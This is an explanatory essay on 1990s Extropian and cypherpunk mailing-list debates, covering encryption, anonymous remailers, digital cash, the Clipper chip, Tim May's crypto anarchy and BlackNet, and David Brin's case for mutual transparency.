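# The 1990s transhumanist debate over mutual transparency and encryption, and later proposals for universal monitoring

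## The Extropian and cypherpunk mailing lists

In the 1990s, members of the Extropian and cypherpunk email lists argued over how people could stay free as surveillance became cheap. The Extropians were a libertarian-leaning movement of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other limits of human biology. The cypherpunks were activists who promoted strong encryption, which in practice no one, including governments, can break without the key. They hoped it would hide private life from the state. David Brin, a physicist and science fiction novelist, proposed mutual transparency instead, under which everyone could observe everyone else, including the powerful.

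The same people had a second argument, about weapons of mass destruction. Many expected new technology to put these weapons within reach of small groups or even individuals, and some asked whether safety would then require watching everyone. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who posted to the Extropians list in the 1990s, returned to the problem in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis."

These debates concern both how to protect liberty when surveillance is easy and how to protect everyone when mass destruction is easy. A solution to one problem can worsen the other, since encryption that hides a dissident from the police will also hide a bomb maker.

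### Who was on the lists

The Extropians preceded the cypherpunks. Max More, a British philosophy graduate who had moved to California, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, as Bostrom (2005) recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. According to Ben Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed*, the first issue had a print run of 50 copies, and the email list followed in 1991. More (1996) recalled in *Re: History/archive of list* that Perry Metzger started the list and soon handed it over.

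List members disagreed about how libertarian the Extropians were. In 1997 Bostrom told the list that Extropianism was transhumanism plus a belief in something like anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets can do everything a state does. More objected that the movement's written principles had never included libertarianism as a defining idea, and Bostrom withdrew the description and apologised in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (1997). Yet one of those principles was "spontaneous order", and Bostrom's later history describes a clear libertarian flavour in the early years, which More afterwards toned down. Most readers of the list had libertarian politics, though the principles did not require them.

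The cypherpunks list began in September 1992. Hughes (1992), its administrator, thanked John Gilmore for space on his computer and Hugh Daniel for setting things up, then asked the first subscribers to tell their friends but not to publish the address yet. Two months later Tim May, another founder, described the group to the Extropians in a message he forwarded as *Cypherpunks List (fwd)* (May, 1992). The list then had about a hundred subscribers. Its name began as a joke by Jude Milhon, an editor at the magazine *Mondo 2000*, and was chosen over more sober suggestions such as "The Cryptography Research Society". May counted socialists and Marxists among the members as well as libertarians. By 1994 the list had 500 or more subscribers, and an archivist writing as dusan (2011), in *Cypherpunks mailing list archive (1992-1998)*, puts the 1997 peak at well over a thousand.

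May's message told the Extropians that several of them were already active among the cypherpunks, and the overlap is easy to document for a few people:

- May himself was, by his own account, an extremely active contributor to the Extropians list until he left around the start of 1994.
- Hal Finney, a programmer, wrote one of the first anonymous remailers with Hughes and explained the technology in *Extropy*.
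- Metzger, who had started the Extropians list, also left it by early 1994; he later ran a mailing list on cryptography.

Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, belonged to the Extropian side. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a portrait of the movement for the British newspaper *The Observer*, called him "chief among the thinkers". *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) names Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who each designed an early scheme for digital money, as notable Extropians alongside Finney and Hanson. Its list is copied from Wikipedia and is weaker evidence than a post from the time, though nobody seems to dispute it.

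### Arguing by email

When a subscriber sends a message to an email list's address, software copies it to all the other subscribers. Anyone can answer, usually by quoting a few lines of the earlier message and replying underneath. Disputes can go on for days, point by point, with several people joining in and no editor to stop them. This format suited people who liked to argue and rewarded stamina.

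May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, compared a busy list to a crowded bar and a quiet one to an empty bar with a few drunks. He much preferred busy lists. He recalled that for most of 1993 the Extropians list had carried more traffic than the cypherpunks list, and that its managers tried to control it with ratings for posters and even quotas on how much a person could write. May thought these measures were worse than the traffic. After he left, daily volume fell from between 30 and 50 messages to between 3 and 10, according to Cromwell (1994), in *Re: Does the List Have a Political Ideology?*. The list still had more than 340 subscribers, about 80 of whom had paid. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded statistics for 23 May to 3 June 1994 that show only 24 messages from 21 people. May is unlikely to have written all the missing messages himself,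 but a prolific poster also prompts replies.

Most subscribers wrote little or nothing, so a post by May or Hanson is good evidence of what its author thought at the time but rather poor evidence of the views of the several hundred people who read it. In *The Cyphernomicon* (1994), his very long collection of answers to cypherpunks' questions, May said that he did not speak for the group and that it had no leader, charter or agreed policy. When he wrote that "most" members believed something, he meant most of the vocal ones.

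The archives also have gaps. The Extropians list was private in its early years, partly so that members could speak without their words reaching an employer, and it opened to the public only in 1996. The public collection holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 contributors over roughly eight years, or more than forty a day, so the list had clearly recovered from its slump. A gap of about a year and a half separates this collection from the archive of the successor list. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, assured an alarmed subscriber that he had kept practically everything since 1991 or 1992, which covers the private years when May and Metzger were writing there. Most of what survives in public from that period was copied elsewhere by someone, as May did with his description of the cypherpunks. The cypherpunks' archive covers 1992 to 1998, which makes their side of the early debate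 much easier to follow.

### Encryption, mixes, nyms and digital cash

The cypherpunks' hopes rested on a few inventions, which Finney explained to *Extropy*'s readers in *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash* (1993). With older ciphers, two people who wanted to write in secret first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, gives each person a linked pair of keys. Alice publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with her public key, but only her secret key will decrypt it, so Bob can write to her privately without having met her. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") let people do this on a home computer.

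Encryption conceals what a message contains. It does not conceal who is writing to whom, and that can be the more dangerous fact. The cryptographer David Chaum's remedy was the mix, a relay that reorders messages and changes their encryption so that an observer cannot match senders to receivers. Suppose Bob wants to reach Alice through two mixes, A and B:

1. Bob encrypts his letter with Alice's public key.
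2. He adds the instruction "forward to Alice" and encrypts the whole with B's public key.
3. He adds "forward to B", encrypts everything again with A's public key, and sends the package to A.
4. A strips off the outer layer with its secret key and sends the rest to B. B strips off the next layer and sends the letter to Alice, who decrypts it.

The operator of A can see that Bob sent something and that it went to B. The operator of B can see that something came from A and went to Alice. Neither can connect Bob with Alice unless they share what they know, so one honest operator is enough to protect him. Someone tapping every line could still try to match messages by their timing, so a mix should collect a batch of messages and send them out in a different order. Hughes and Finney's remailer fell short of this design. May told the Extropians in 1992 that it forwarded mail anonymously but that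 its security was still only "manual".

Alice can also use her secret key to transform a message into a digital signature, which anyone can check with her public key. A person who signs everything with one key pair, and never connects that pair to a legal name, has a nym, a lasting identity with a reputation but no known owner. Readers can reply to a nym because its owner can attach a return address that only a mix can decrypt.

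Digital cash was meant to do the same for payments. In Finney's simplified version, a bank issues notes as signed messages with serial numbers and refuses any number it has already redeemed, so nobody can spend a copy. That alone would let the bank trace every note from the customer who withdrew it to the shop that deposited it. Chaum's blind signature prevents this by letting the customer alter the serial number during the withdrawal without invalidating the bank's signature. In *Achieving Electronic Privacy* (Scientific American, 1992), Chaum worried that separate records of calls, purchases and taxes could be linked into one dossier on a person's life. Finney shared this worry and had little faith in the usual remedy of a privacy law, because he thought officials would struggle to enforce it and would exempt themselves from it.

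### The Clipper chip

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), issued on 16 April, gave both lists a concrete policy to argue about. It announced the Clipper chip, a device that would scramble telephone calls while keeping them open to wiretaps. The chip relied on key escrow, a scheme in which someone holds copies of encryption keys so that authorities can read messages. The manufacturer would deposit two key parts for each chip in two separate databases, and investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both. The programme was voluntary, but in the accompanying answers the United States government declined to accept that every American "is entitled to an unbreakable commercial encryption product". The cipher would stay classified, although the government offered to let outside experts examine it.

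May forwarded the accompanying fact sheet to the cypherpunks the same day. In *(fwd) White House Public Encryption Management Fact Sheet* (1993), he suspected that officials would use civil forfeiture laws to frighten people into compliance, and he proposed a cypherpunk version of the atomic scientists' doomsday clock, set at ten minutes to midnight.

Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that more sober critics asked why criminals would use a system that the government had announced in advance it could decrypt. Others asked who would guard the key databases, and why anyone should trust a secret cipher from the National Security Agency. Matt Blaze was then a researcher at AT&T, the only company that ever made a full product around the scheme. In 1994 he found that users could keep the strong cipher while defeating the government's access, and *The New York Times* covered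 the story.

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls that discovery the final blow to Clipper. The government kept looking for a more acceptable form of key escrow, but by 1997 the case against it was overwhelming. A parallel dispute over encryption exports lasted longer. American law had treated strong encryption as a munition, so many firms sold weaker versions abroad. The Clinton administration began loosening the rules in 1996 and lifted nearly all restrictions on retail products in September 1999.

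*A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the government's decisive reason for giving in as unknown, but argues that it was industry's warning about lost growth abroad. If that is right, the affair does not show that cryptography defeats governments by itself, because engineers had to find the flaw and companies and campaigners had to lobby. A cypherpunk could still take Clipper as proof that the state would always want a copy of the key, while someone who agreed with Brin could answer that public scrutiny had beaten a secretive agency.

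### Why nanotechnology led to weapons

The Extropians used the term "molecular nanotechnology" for proposed machines, called assemblers, that would build objects atom by atom and might copy themselves. The physicist Richard Feynman had raised the possibility of engineering at that scale in a 1959 talk. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* argued that assemblers were feasible and explored their consequences, and his *Nanosystems* (1992) supplied the technical analysis. The issue of *Extropy* that carried Finney's article on digital cash also had a piece on nanocomputers and a review of *Nanosystems*, according to the contents list in Neural's *Extropy n.2*. Some readers had a personal stake in the technology, including More, who had signed up to have his body frozen at death. Mature nanotechnology was the leading hope for reviving frozen patients.

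That is a reason to be a little wary of their confidence. The chemist Richard Smalley held that non-biological assemblers were impossible, and mainstream nanotechnologists distanced themselves from Drexler. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he was sympathetic to Drexler, and he acknowledged that nobody could know in advance how hard the machines would be to build.

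Still, the worry about weapons follows if one accepts the premise. Bostrom lists the rapid creation of vast arsenals among the consequences of a mature nanotechnology, next to cures for most disease. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which must be produced in large plants that inspectors can find, whereas an assembler would need common raw materials and a design. If it could also copy itself once an hour, and had enough raw materials and energy, a single machine would become more than sixteen million within a day (2 multiplied by itself 24 times). Other technologies that copy themselves, such as an engineered virus, could raise the same problem. In each case the scarce ingredient would be information, and one person can encrypt a weapon design and send it to another through a chain of mixes.

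## Tim May's case for untraceable communication

The idea of selling dangerous information through a chain of mixes is older than either mailing list. In 1987 Phil Salin asked his friend Tim May to review the business plan for the American Information Exchange, an online market for information. May (1995), in *Laws, Politics, and Crypto Anarchy*, recalled telling Salin that no employer could let staff use it, because an engineer with an untraceable pseudonym could sell the company's trade secrets to its competitors. Military secrets could be sold the same way. May called this imagined market for secrets BlackNet.

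He came to welcome the society in which such a market could operate, and named it crypto anarchy. He expected encrypted, untraceable dealings to put much of life beyond any state's control. By "anarchy" he meant the absence of a ruler, and he did not think disorder would follow. May (1992) posted *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* to the cypherpunks in November 1992, explaining that he had written it in mid-1988, handed it out at two conferences that year and read it aloud at the group's founding meeting. When Greg Downing, a reader of the Extropians list, asked a year later what Extropians should do about government, May (1993) replied with the manifesto.

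### From cheap encryption to invisible markets

May's argument starts from the premise that encrypting a message is far easier than breaking the encryption. A home computer can encrypt a message in moments, while trying every possible key might take more energy than the universe contains. In *The Cyphernomicon*, May cautioned that "all crypto is economics", since a spy can always bribe someone for the key or break in and steal it.

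May then asked what a government would have to control to stop people using untraceable communication. *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* (May, 1994) described a network as links, which carry messages, and nodes, the computers at either end. Outsiders can see into some of these but not others. If a government reads everything that crosses the links but lets people keep private computers, a user can encrypt a message at home and disguise it as something innocent before sending it, so the government learns no more than if it had left the links alone.

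One way May described to disguise a message was to hide it on a digital audio tape. Each sound sample on the tape is a number whose last binary digit is mostly noise, and a message can replace those digits without audibly changing the sound. In *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet*, May (1997) put the capacity of a two-hour tape at 160 megabytes. At one bit per sample, the standard format holds about 86 megabytes, still enough for dozens of long books.

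A ban would therefore have to be enforced inside people's homes. May listed random searches, aggressive video surveillance and perhaps limits on owning a computer or modem. He expected anything milder to fail, so he saw no stable compromise between a police state and crypto anarchy.

Private messages become a market once strangers can find each other and pay. In 1993 May showed how they could find each other by setting up a working BlackNet:

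1. BlackNet's operator posts an advertisement and a public key to a public forum, through a chain of remailers.
2. A seller encrypts an offer with that key, encloses a public key of her own, and posts the result to a forum by the same route.
3. The operator downloads the forum's messages, as many other readers do, and decrypts the one meant for him.
4. He posts a reply that only the seller can decrypt.

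Neither party learns who the other is. An observer cannot identify the recipient either, because every reader receives the same messages. May intended BlackNet only as a demonstration and soon admitted he was behind it, but somebody offered to sell him information on how the CIA was targeting African diplomats in Washington. Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, told its employees to report any contact with BlackNet.

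BlackNet had no means of payment, and in 1994 May thought digital money was probably the weakest part of the scheme. The simple version that Finney had explained to the Extropians hides the customer's identity, but the shop must still deposit its notes in a bank account. A seller of stolen secrets needs to hide the deposit as well. By 1997 May believed that Ian Goldberg, a researcher at Berkeley, and others had found a way to hide it by letting anyone act as a moneychanger between customer and bank.

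Because no court would enforce a contract in such a market, May relied on reputation and on escrow agents, who hold the payment until both sides have performed. His example was "Esther", an escrow agent known only by a pseudonym. She stays honest as long as she would lose more from a ruined reputation than she could gain by theft. If her reputation will bring in $50,000 in future fees, she would lose by stealing a $5,000 deposit but profit by stealing $1 million. May suggested dividing large sums among several agents and advised people never to have too much at stake in one deal. The system therefore suits small, repeated trades much better than large, one-time ones.

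### What May expected to happen to laws and taxes

May expected laws about information to weaken first. American law at the time stopped lenders from using most credit records more than seven years old. A lender who wanted to know about an older bankruptcy could query a database in Belize through remailers and pay with digital cash. May called this "regulatory arbitrage", a phrase he credited to Hughes. He thought a woman whose government banned information about birth control could use the same method.

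May also predicted that encryption would severely reduce tax collection. He told an interviewer that "long-term, this stuff nukes tax collection", according to Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet, and in November 1993 he wrote that strong encryption meant "a nearly total collapse in taxation abilities". In the same message he conceded that someone who worked for Lockheed or behind the counter at Safeway would remain visible and pay as before. But he expected consultants, writers and sellers of information to hide much of their income, and other taxpayers to lose support for the system as they heard about it, perhaps until they revolted. In 1997 he guessed that major effects on taxation would take decades.

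The last part of this forecast depends more on politics than on cryptography. May expected jealousy and anger to lead people to evade tax themselves, but people who cannot hide their wages might just as easily vote for a crackdown on those who can.

May asked himself in 1994 whether all this was a good thing and answered "Mostly yes." Elsewhere he wrote that democracy had "run amok" because voters had learned to pick their neighbours' pockets. He first answered a question about what would happen to people on welfare with "So?", then argued that losing it would free them from dependency and leave taxpayers with more to give to charity. Crypto anarchy appealed to him partly because he did not need to persuade a majority, since people who wanted to leave the system would do so one at a time.

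May also argued that nobody could stop untraceable communication, which fits poorly with his advice to readers. In November 1993 he urged them to keep fighting Clipper. In *The Cyphernomicon* he set the goal of spreading encryption so widely that a ban would cost too much, and added that even this was not always a guarantee. By May's account, Finney and others disputed parts of the inevitability argument.

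### Privacy without May's politics

Many cypherpunks wanted the same tools for a more modest reason. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993, Hughes defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". He distinguished a private matter, which a person doesn't want the whole world to know, from a secret, which the person wants nobody to know. When he bought a magazine with cash, the shop assistant had no need to learn his name. He argued that a payment system that identifies every customer automatically takes away their choice about whether to reveal who they are. Hughes concluded that an open society needs anonymous payments, strong encryption, and digital signatures for people who want to identify themselves.

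Hughes made no forecast about taxes in his manifesto and expressed no hope that governments would collapse. He even wrote that privacy must be part of a "social contract", because it depends on other people's cooperation. But he deplored controls on cryptography, and because he valued free speech above privacy, he also opposed laws that would stop companies from talking about their customers. He thought people would have to protect themselves by revealing less.

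Finney made a similar argument in *Extropy*. He hoped that cryptography would put individuals and organisations on an equal footing and let people control information about themselves, because only they would hold the keys. He mentioned in passing a prediction that digital cash might first succeed on a black market, but did not present this as an attraction. In a separate post, *Digital Cash & Privacy*, he also named dossiers on people's spending as a concern.

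May described one camp that expected encryption mainly to preserve existing freedoms and another that expected it to create new kinds of transactions. He described himself as a vocal spokesman for the second camp. The possibility of these new transactions disturbed several cypherpunks who had thought it through.

The two camps disagreed about dossiers in particular. Finney wanted digital cash so that nobody could compile them, while May wanted it partly so that people could buy them. May's offshore database of old bankruptcies is a dossier that the debtor cannot correct or escape. He opposed data protection laws and laws to stop employers from reading employees' email. His position protects anyone who holds an encryption key, including people who keep files on others.

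The two cases are harder to separate in practice. A payment system that hides the buyer of a magazine will also hide the buyer of a stolen document. One possible compromise is to hide the payer but identify the recipient. Hughes could then buy his magazine in private, while an extortionist could not collect a ransom without exposing an account. May reported in 1997 that Chaum seemed to be moving towards a partly traceable version that bankers or regulators could accept. May thought moneychangers would defeat any such limit, because two exchanges that each hid one party could combine to hide both. If he was right, accepting the modest case for digital cash would also mean allowing most of May's markets. If regulators could police the moneychangers, it would not, and his claim that there was no middle ground would be wrong about money, even if it is right about messages.

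### The harms May admitted

May acknowledged that bad people would use these tools too. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, he wrote that many of the state's objections would be valid. He predicted a trade in national secrets and stolen goods, and "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". In *The Cyphernomicon*, he added kidnapping, bribery, blackmail, child molesters who encrypt their diaries, and a wider gap between rich and poor.

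May explained why murder for hire would become easier to arrange. Somebody who wants to hire a killer has to ask around, and the person who answers may be an undercover police officer. With anonymous messages the two never meet, and an escrow agent can hold the fee until the victim is dead. Extortion would also become easier, since police often catch extortionists when they collect the money. May recalled that Eric Drexler, the theorist of molecular nanotechnology, was aghast when he heard about this in 1988 and called it immoral even to keep working out the implications. May later debated the subject on the Extropians list with Robin Hanson and the economist and anarcho-capitalist theorist David Friedman.

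May argued that every liberty shelters some crime. Plotters meet behind closed doors, yet free countries do not put cameras in every bedroom. He also argued that developing an idea is not an act of force, so he had no duty to show that its overall effects would be good before promoting it. He thought people could reduce the danger, for instance by never linking a nym to a physical identity and by announcing in advance that they would not pay extortionists. He accepted that some people would die as a result of refusals to pay, and that the problem needed more thought.

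May's main argument was that states had killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, far more than he could imagine contract killers ever killing. He was probably right about the numbers, since contract killers would have to murder a million people a year for a century to match that total. But whether crypto anarchy would save lives depends on how many killings by states it would prevent and how many private ones it would add, and the totals do not show either. His worst cases were Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot, and he offered little reason to think that encryption would have stopped them.

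May did not think all the killings would be bad, either. In *The Cyphernomicon* he wrote that politicians who restricted guns should be killed, and that anonymous assassination services would be "a tool of liberty". Later in the same chapter he denied that he was advocating the killing of members of Congress. A reader could accept everything he said about closed doors and still reject this, and it weakens his assurance that dealings under crypto anarchy would be voluntary. May had argued that threats of force would fail because the parties to a transaction would not know each other's identities and could withdraw at any time. That is true of the buyer and the seller, but the victim can be identified and found, and never agreed to take part.

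### Weapons of mass destruction

The founding texts do not analyze weapons of mass destruction. The two manifestos and Finney's article never mention them. May's *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* mentions terrorists but not these weapons, and his chapter on crypto anarchy in *The Cyphernomicon* has only a few remarks about them.

In one of them, May asked how anyone could know that crypto anarchy would not bring "barbarism, nuclear war, and terror". He answered that nobody could, and repeated his comparison with the crimes of states. He said that asking whether crypto anarchy would lead to nuclear blackmail was like asking whether freedom would, and he answered both questions with "maybe, but so what?"

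May also asked whether any technology should be stopped before people put it to use. He had once mostly answered no, with nuclear and biological weapons as the only clear exception, but the dispute over key escrow had made him reconsider. He then described the danger of surveillance cameras in the home, so he seems to have been adding surveillance systems to the exceptions, not removing weapons from them. He did not ask how anyone could stop a biological weapon if its designers could share their work without a trace. Yet he listed weapons, along with medical experiments and pornography, among the subjects that "data havens", his anonymous stores of forbidden information, might cover.

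The chapter also contains an early mention of universal recording. May quoted James Donald, another cypherpunk, who joked in September 1994 that the government could prevent contract killings by making everyone carry a tape recorder and deposit the tapes with the authorities. Donald, who meant the proposal to be obviously intolerable, added that it would also help with "plutonium smuggling" and with discrimination against the politically correct.

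By 1997 May was counting nuclear terrorists among the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse", his name for the villains whom officials invoked to justify controls on encryption. He pointed out that the smugglers of nuclear material from the former Soviet Union were apparently gangsters and their allies in the intelligence services, who would have strong encryption whatever the law said. That is a fair reply to a proposal for key escrow, but it does not address the weapons themselves. His comparison with the crimes of states holds only if private killers operate on a small scale, and a single engineered plague could kill as many people as a world war. Some Extropians expected nanotechnology to give individuals the power to kill on that scale. May was sceptical of the grander predictions about nanotechnology, which may be why he never revised his comparison.

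### Goods and bodies stay in the physical world

Critics on the lists objected to crypto anarchy by saying, "You can't eat cyberspace." Someone who earns a fortune under a pseudonym still has to buy food and live in a house, which neighbours and tax inspectors can see.

May replied that people already know how to move hidden money. A company that exists only online can hire its owner as a consultant, and tax authorities do not demand proof that a consultant gave any advice. Others use false invoices or works of art. A spy paid a million dollars for the design of a computer chip could keep it in European bank accounts and spend it on holidays there. The owner can also spend some of the money on more information without ever taking it off the network.

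This is a reasonable answer for the consultants and spies May had in mind, but it covers much less of the economy than "collapse of governments", the phrase in his message signature, suggests. May's manifesto described a market in "any and all material which can be put into words and pictures", and most of what people buy can't be. A government that could see no electronic payments could still tax land, buildings, fuel and goods in shops, and inspect factories. *Crypto anarchism*, an encyclopedia article copied from Wikipedia, gives Silk Road as a later example of an illegal market that accepted only bitcoin. The drugs sold there still had to be physically delivered to buyers.

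The same limit applies to violence. May acknowledged that anonymous payment does not reduce the risk to the hired killer, and that kidnapping remains risky because somebody has to seize the victim. Mike McNally, whom he quoted, argued that even the customer could be found out in many ways. Conspirators can always betray one another. Ordinary detective work would therefore still work, making crypto anarchy less dangerous than its critics feared, though also less liberating than May hoped.

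Detective work would give little protection against a weapon that needed only a design and common materials. Someone could build it in a private room, and the police could catch them only by watching the room.

Cameras in rooms would also undermine May's argument, because his opaque node is a computer with somebody sitting at it. A camera above the keyboard can record a message before the computer encrypts it, along with the password that protects the key. May had imagined that parents would install such cameras to watch their children, and that families going on holiday would pay a security company to monitor the pictures from a central office. A government would then make the connection compulsory.

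## David Brin's case for mutual transparency

David Brin also expected cameras to appear even in rooms where people type secret messages. While Tim May hoped encryption would put private dealings beyond any government's reach, Brin thought cameras would spread regardless and the powerful would always have the best ones, so everyone else should insist on being able to watch the powerful in return. He called this mutual or reciprocal transparency.

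### From *Earth* to *The Transparent Society*

Brin explored the idea in his novel *Earth*, which he dates to 1989 and which is set about fifty years ahead, in a society where secrecy is technically impossible and morally suspect. In an interview with Stentz in *Unmasked Society* (1997), Brin explained that in the novel a radical generation had come to see secrecy as the root of human evil and had won, and its own children were now rebelling. The radicals' rise included a world war against Switzerland, which Brin says on *DAVID BRIN's transparency page* was for dramatic effect. He told Stentz that he was not a radical in either direction, so the novel is a poor guide to what he wanted.

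Brin argued for openness in his own voice in 1992, at a conference of librarians in Chicago. Elon University's archive of predictions quotes him calling secrecy "the equivalent of cancer" in an information society, because secrets would grow into "new crises, new weapons, new errors". *Wired* magazine published his article on cameras and privacy in December 1996, and much of it reappeared in the first chapter of his book.

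Brin (1998) made his full case in *The Transparent Society*, where he warned that the biggest threat to freedom was that too few people, rather than too many, would use surveillance technology. The book won a freedom of speech award from the American Library Association. In *Transparent Society*, The Low Golden Willow (1997), a member of the Extropians list who had read the manuscript, liked most of its ideas but described it as "an expression of attitude" more than a coherent logical argument.

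### The two cities

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of the book, Brin asks the reader to imagine two cities ten or twenty years in the future. Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post and rooftop, and almost no street crime.

In the first city, the cameras send their pictures only to the police, who use software to look for offences against public order, or perhaps against approved opinion. Most residents may not know the cameras exist. Officials can claim to have dismantled them when they have only made them smaller.

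In the second city, anyone can use a wristwatch television to see the picture from any camera. A woman out walking at night checks that nobody is waiting around the next corner, and a parent finds a child who has wandered off. A police officer arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care, because she knows strangers may be watching. Homes are off limits, but citizens can watch police headquarters. They can even watch the camera control room, to make sure the officers in it look only for violent crime.

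Both cities have the same cameras, so the comparison is only about who can see the pictures. It leaves out a third city with few or no cameras, which many readers would prefer to either. Brin justified this by saying that the cameras were coming anyway, and he admitted that he would find it hard to get used to living in either of his two cities.

His evidence that this future had begun came mostly from Britain, which by his count had more than 300,000 cameras. He reported that crime in and near the watched parts of King's Lynn, an English town, had fallen to one seventieth of its former level. He did not compare King's Lynn with similar towns without cameras, so the figure is weak evidence that the cameras caused the drop. The polls he mentioned, which showed that the public liked the cameras, matter more to his argument, since people are unlikely to vote against something they like. But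 the British cameras sent their images to the police, as in the first city, so they are no evidence that the second city would work.

Brin called his story an oversimplification and listed questions it leaves open. One was whether anybody should be able to use software to search every crowd in the city for a particular face. He suggested that people might respond with their own search programs, which would alert them to whoever was watching. That would deter a nosy neighbour, but it would do much less for a woman hiding from a violent former husband, because she would learn of his search only after he had found her.

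### The steps of the argument

Brin spread his reasoning over many examples and asides, but it comes down to five steps:

1. Cameras and databases will spread whatever the law says. This is a forecast.
2. Rules and tools for secrecy will bind the weak more than the strong. This is partly a forecast and partly a generalisation about power.
3. Free societies arose because citizens learned to hold the powerful to account, which they can do only if they can see what the powerful are doing. This is a claim about history.
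4. Freedom matters more than privacy if people cannot have both. This is a value judgement.
5. People should therefore open the view in every direction.

Brin's forecast about cameras was a good one. He noted that the price of a disguised camera had dropped from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997. Most people now carry a camera in their phone. He was less certain than his reputation suggests. Early in chapter one he wrote that it was "far too late" to prevent the invasion of cameras and databases, but later in the chapter he said it was still unclear whether transparency was inevitable. The law professor Michael Froomkin, in *The Death of Privacy?*, found Brin's case disturbingly strong but concluded that all was not yet lost.

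Laws can also restrict what people do with pictures and records already collected, but Brin expected people to evade these laws. In *Akademos*, a 1998 summary of the book, he reported that credit companies were already sending old bankruptcy records to offshore "data havens" to get around the seven-year limit. He used this example to warn of a black market in forbidden knowledge. May had used it to show what untraceable networks would make possible.

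Brin argued that secrecy rules favour the strong, and he liked to quote the novelist Robert Heinlein, who said that privacy laws only make the bugs smaller. On this view, the rich and the police will have the devices legally or otherwise, while ordinary people obey the law and go without. Brin added in *Akademos* that it is much easier to check that you know something than to check that somebody else does not. A citizen who demands to see a police camera's picture can tell whether she got it, but if she demands that the police stop looking, she can never be sure they have.

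This is a good point, but it does not fully support Brin's case. A citizen can verify that she sees the cameras she has been told about, but not that there are no others, or that the control room on her screen is the only one. A police force that can evade a privacy law can evade an openness law in much the same way, and Brin would have to rely on insiders to expose the evasion.

### Did accountability make people free?

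Brin argued that criticism is the only cure for error, but that leaders hate to hear it. In closed societies, he said, they silence their critics and go on to make terrible mistakes. He thought that science, courts, markets and democracy had all succeeded by making people answer to their rivals. He noted that nearly every new country in Latin America had copied the checks and balances of the United States constitution, yet none had stayed consistently free. In his view, the difference was a popular culture, from folk tales to Hollywood, that taught Americans to suspect authority.

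Brin went further when he told Stentz that nobody could name a society that had become freer by spreading "masks, chadors and armor plates". The secret ballot is a counterexample, since it protects voters from landlords and employers by hiding how they voted.

Brin also asked Stentz which would have stopped Hitler, an old law protecting his victims or early exposure of every dark secret in the Nazi Party. Peter McCluskey would have answered neither. In his page-by-page review, *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, he pointed out that large parts of the population had openly supported slavery, apartheid and witch burnings, and that the Nazis had been open about some of their crimes. He concluded that helping minorities hide from hostile majorities was more important than uncovering secret plots.

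Brin had a reasonable case that openness checks corruption and blunders, and McCluskey's examples do not refute it. But they show that a majority can see exactly what is happening and approve of it, so openness lets the public stop an official who abuses a minority only if the public wants to.

In an author's note on AbeBooks, Brin wrote that freedom "must come first in our list of priorities". He thought people could probably keep both their freedom and some privacy, and hoped nobody would have to choose between them.

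The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib in 2013, adapted a table from the book that shows how Brin reached his conclusion:

| | Government uses surveillance technology | Government lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizens use it** | Transparent society | Unstable government |
| **Citizens lack it** | Oppression | Privacy utopia |

Brin's first city represents oppression, and his second represents the transparent society. He thought the privacy utopia was unreachable because nobody could suppress surveillance technology. Kling added that anyone who tried to stop others from using it would probably need surveillance to catch them.

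Many libertarians would prefer that citizens have the technology and the government go without it. Brin replied that a weak or blind government is dangerous too, because an emergency lets a charismatic leader claim new powers at once, and he cited Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1933. McCluskey objected that Brin had not shown that these governments were any blinder than similar ones that stayed free. Brin quotes Robin Hanson in chapter one on the harm done by unequal information, but Hanson (1997) told the Extropians in *Transparent Society* that he thought the weakest part of the draft was its claim that everyone is as suspect as governments.

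### Privacy and "strong privacy"

Brin said repeatedly that he liked privacy. He called it "a highly desirable product of liberty", by which he meant that people who control their government can demand some privacy, especially at home and with those closest to them. He did not think that privacy produced liberty, since people who had private bedrooms but could not see what their rulers were doing could lose both.

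Brin used the term "strong privacy" for the belief that people can best protect freedom by restricting the flow of information. He applied it to two camps. Groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union wanted laws like those in Europe to limit what companies and agencies could do with personal data. The cypherpunks, among whom Brin named Hal Finney and May, wanted the government not to interfere while individuals concealed themselves with encryption and anonymity. Brin thought the laws would fail and that encryption would mainly benefit the people most skilled at using it, who would become a new elite.

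Brin used a restaurant to explain how openness could protect privacy. Diners can talk quietly in a crowded room because anyone who stares at them risks being caught. If a regulator put up paper screens between the tables to stop people looking, a voyeur could poke a hole in the paper and stare for as long as he liked, since nobody could see him.

Brin's restaurant analogy works for people who stare in person. McCluskey replied that a voyeur could film the whole restaurant and watch the recording at home. Nobody in the room would feel singled out, and the only people likely to notice him would be doing the same thing. Catching him would require cameras in his home, which Brin had promised not to allow.

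Brin disagreed with Eric Hughes, who wanted each person to decide what to reveal. Brin pointed out that keeping a secret denies knowledge to somebody else. He wanted to settle the conflict by asking how much harm a fact could plausibly do if it got out unfairly. A person's choice of salad dressing could do no harm, so shops might as well know it.

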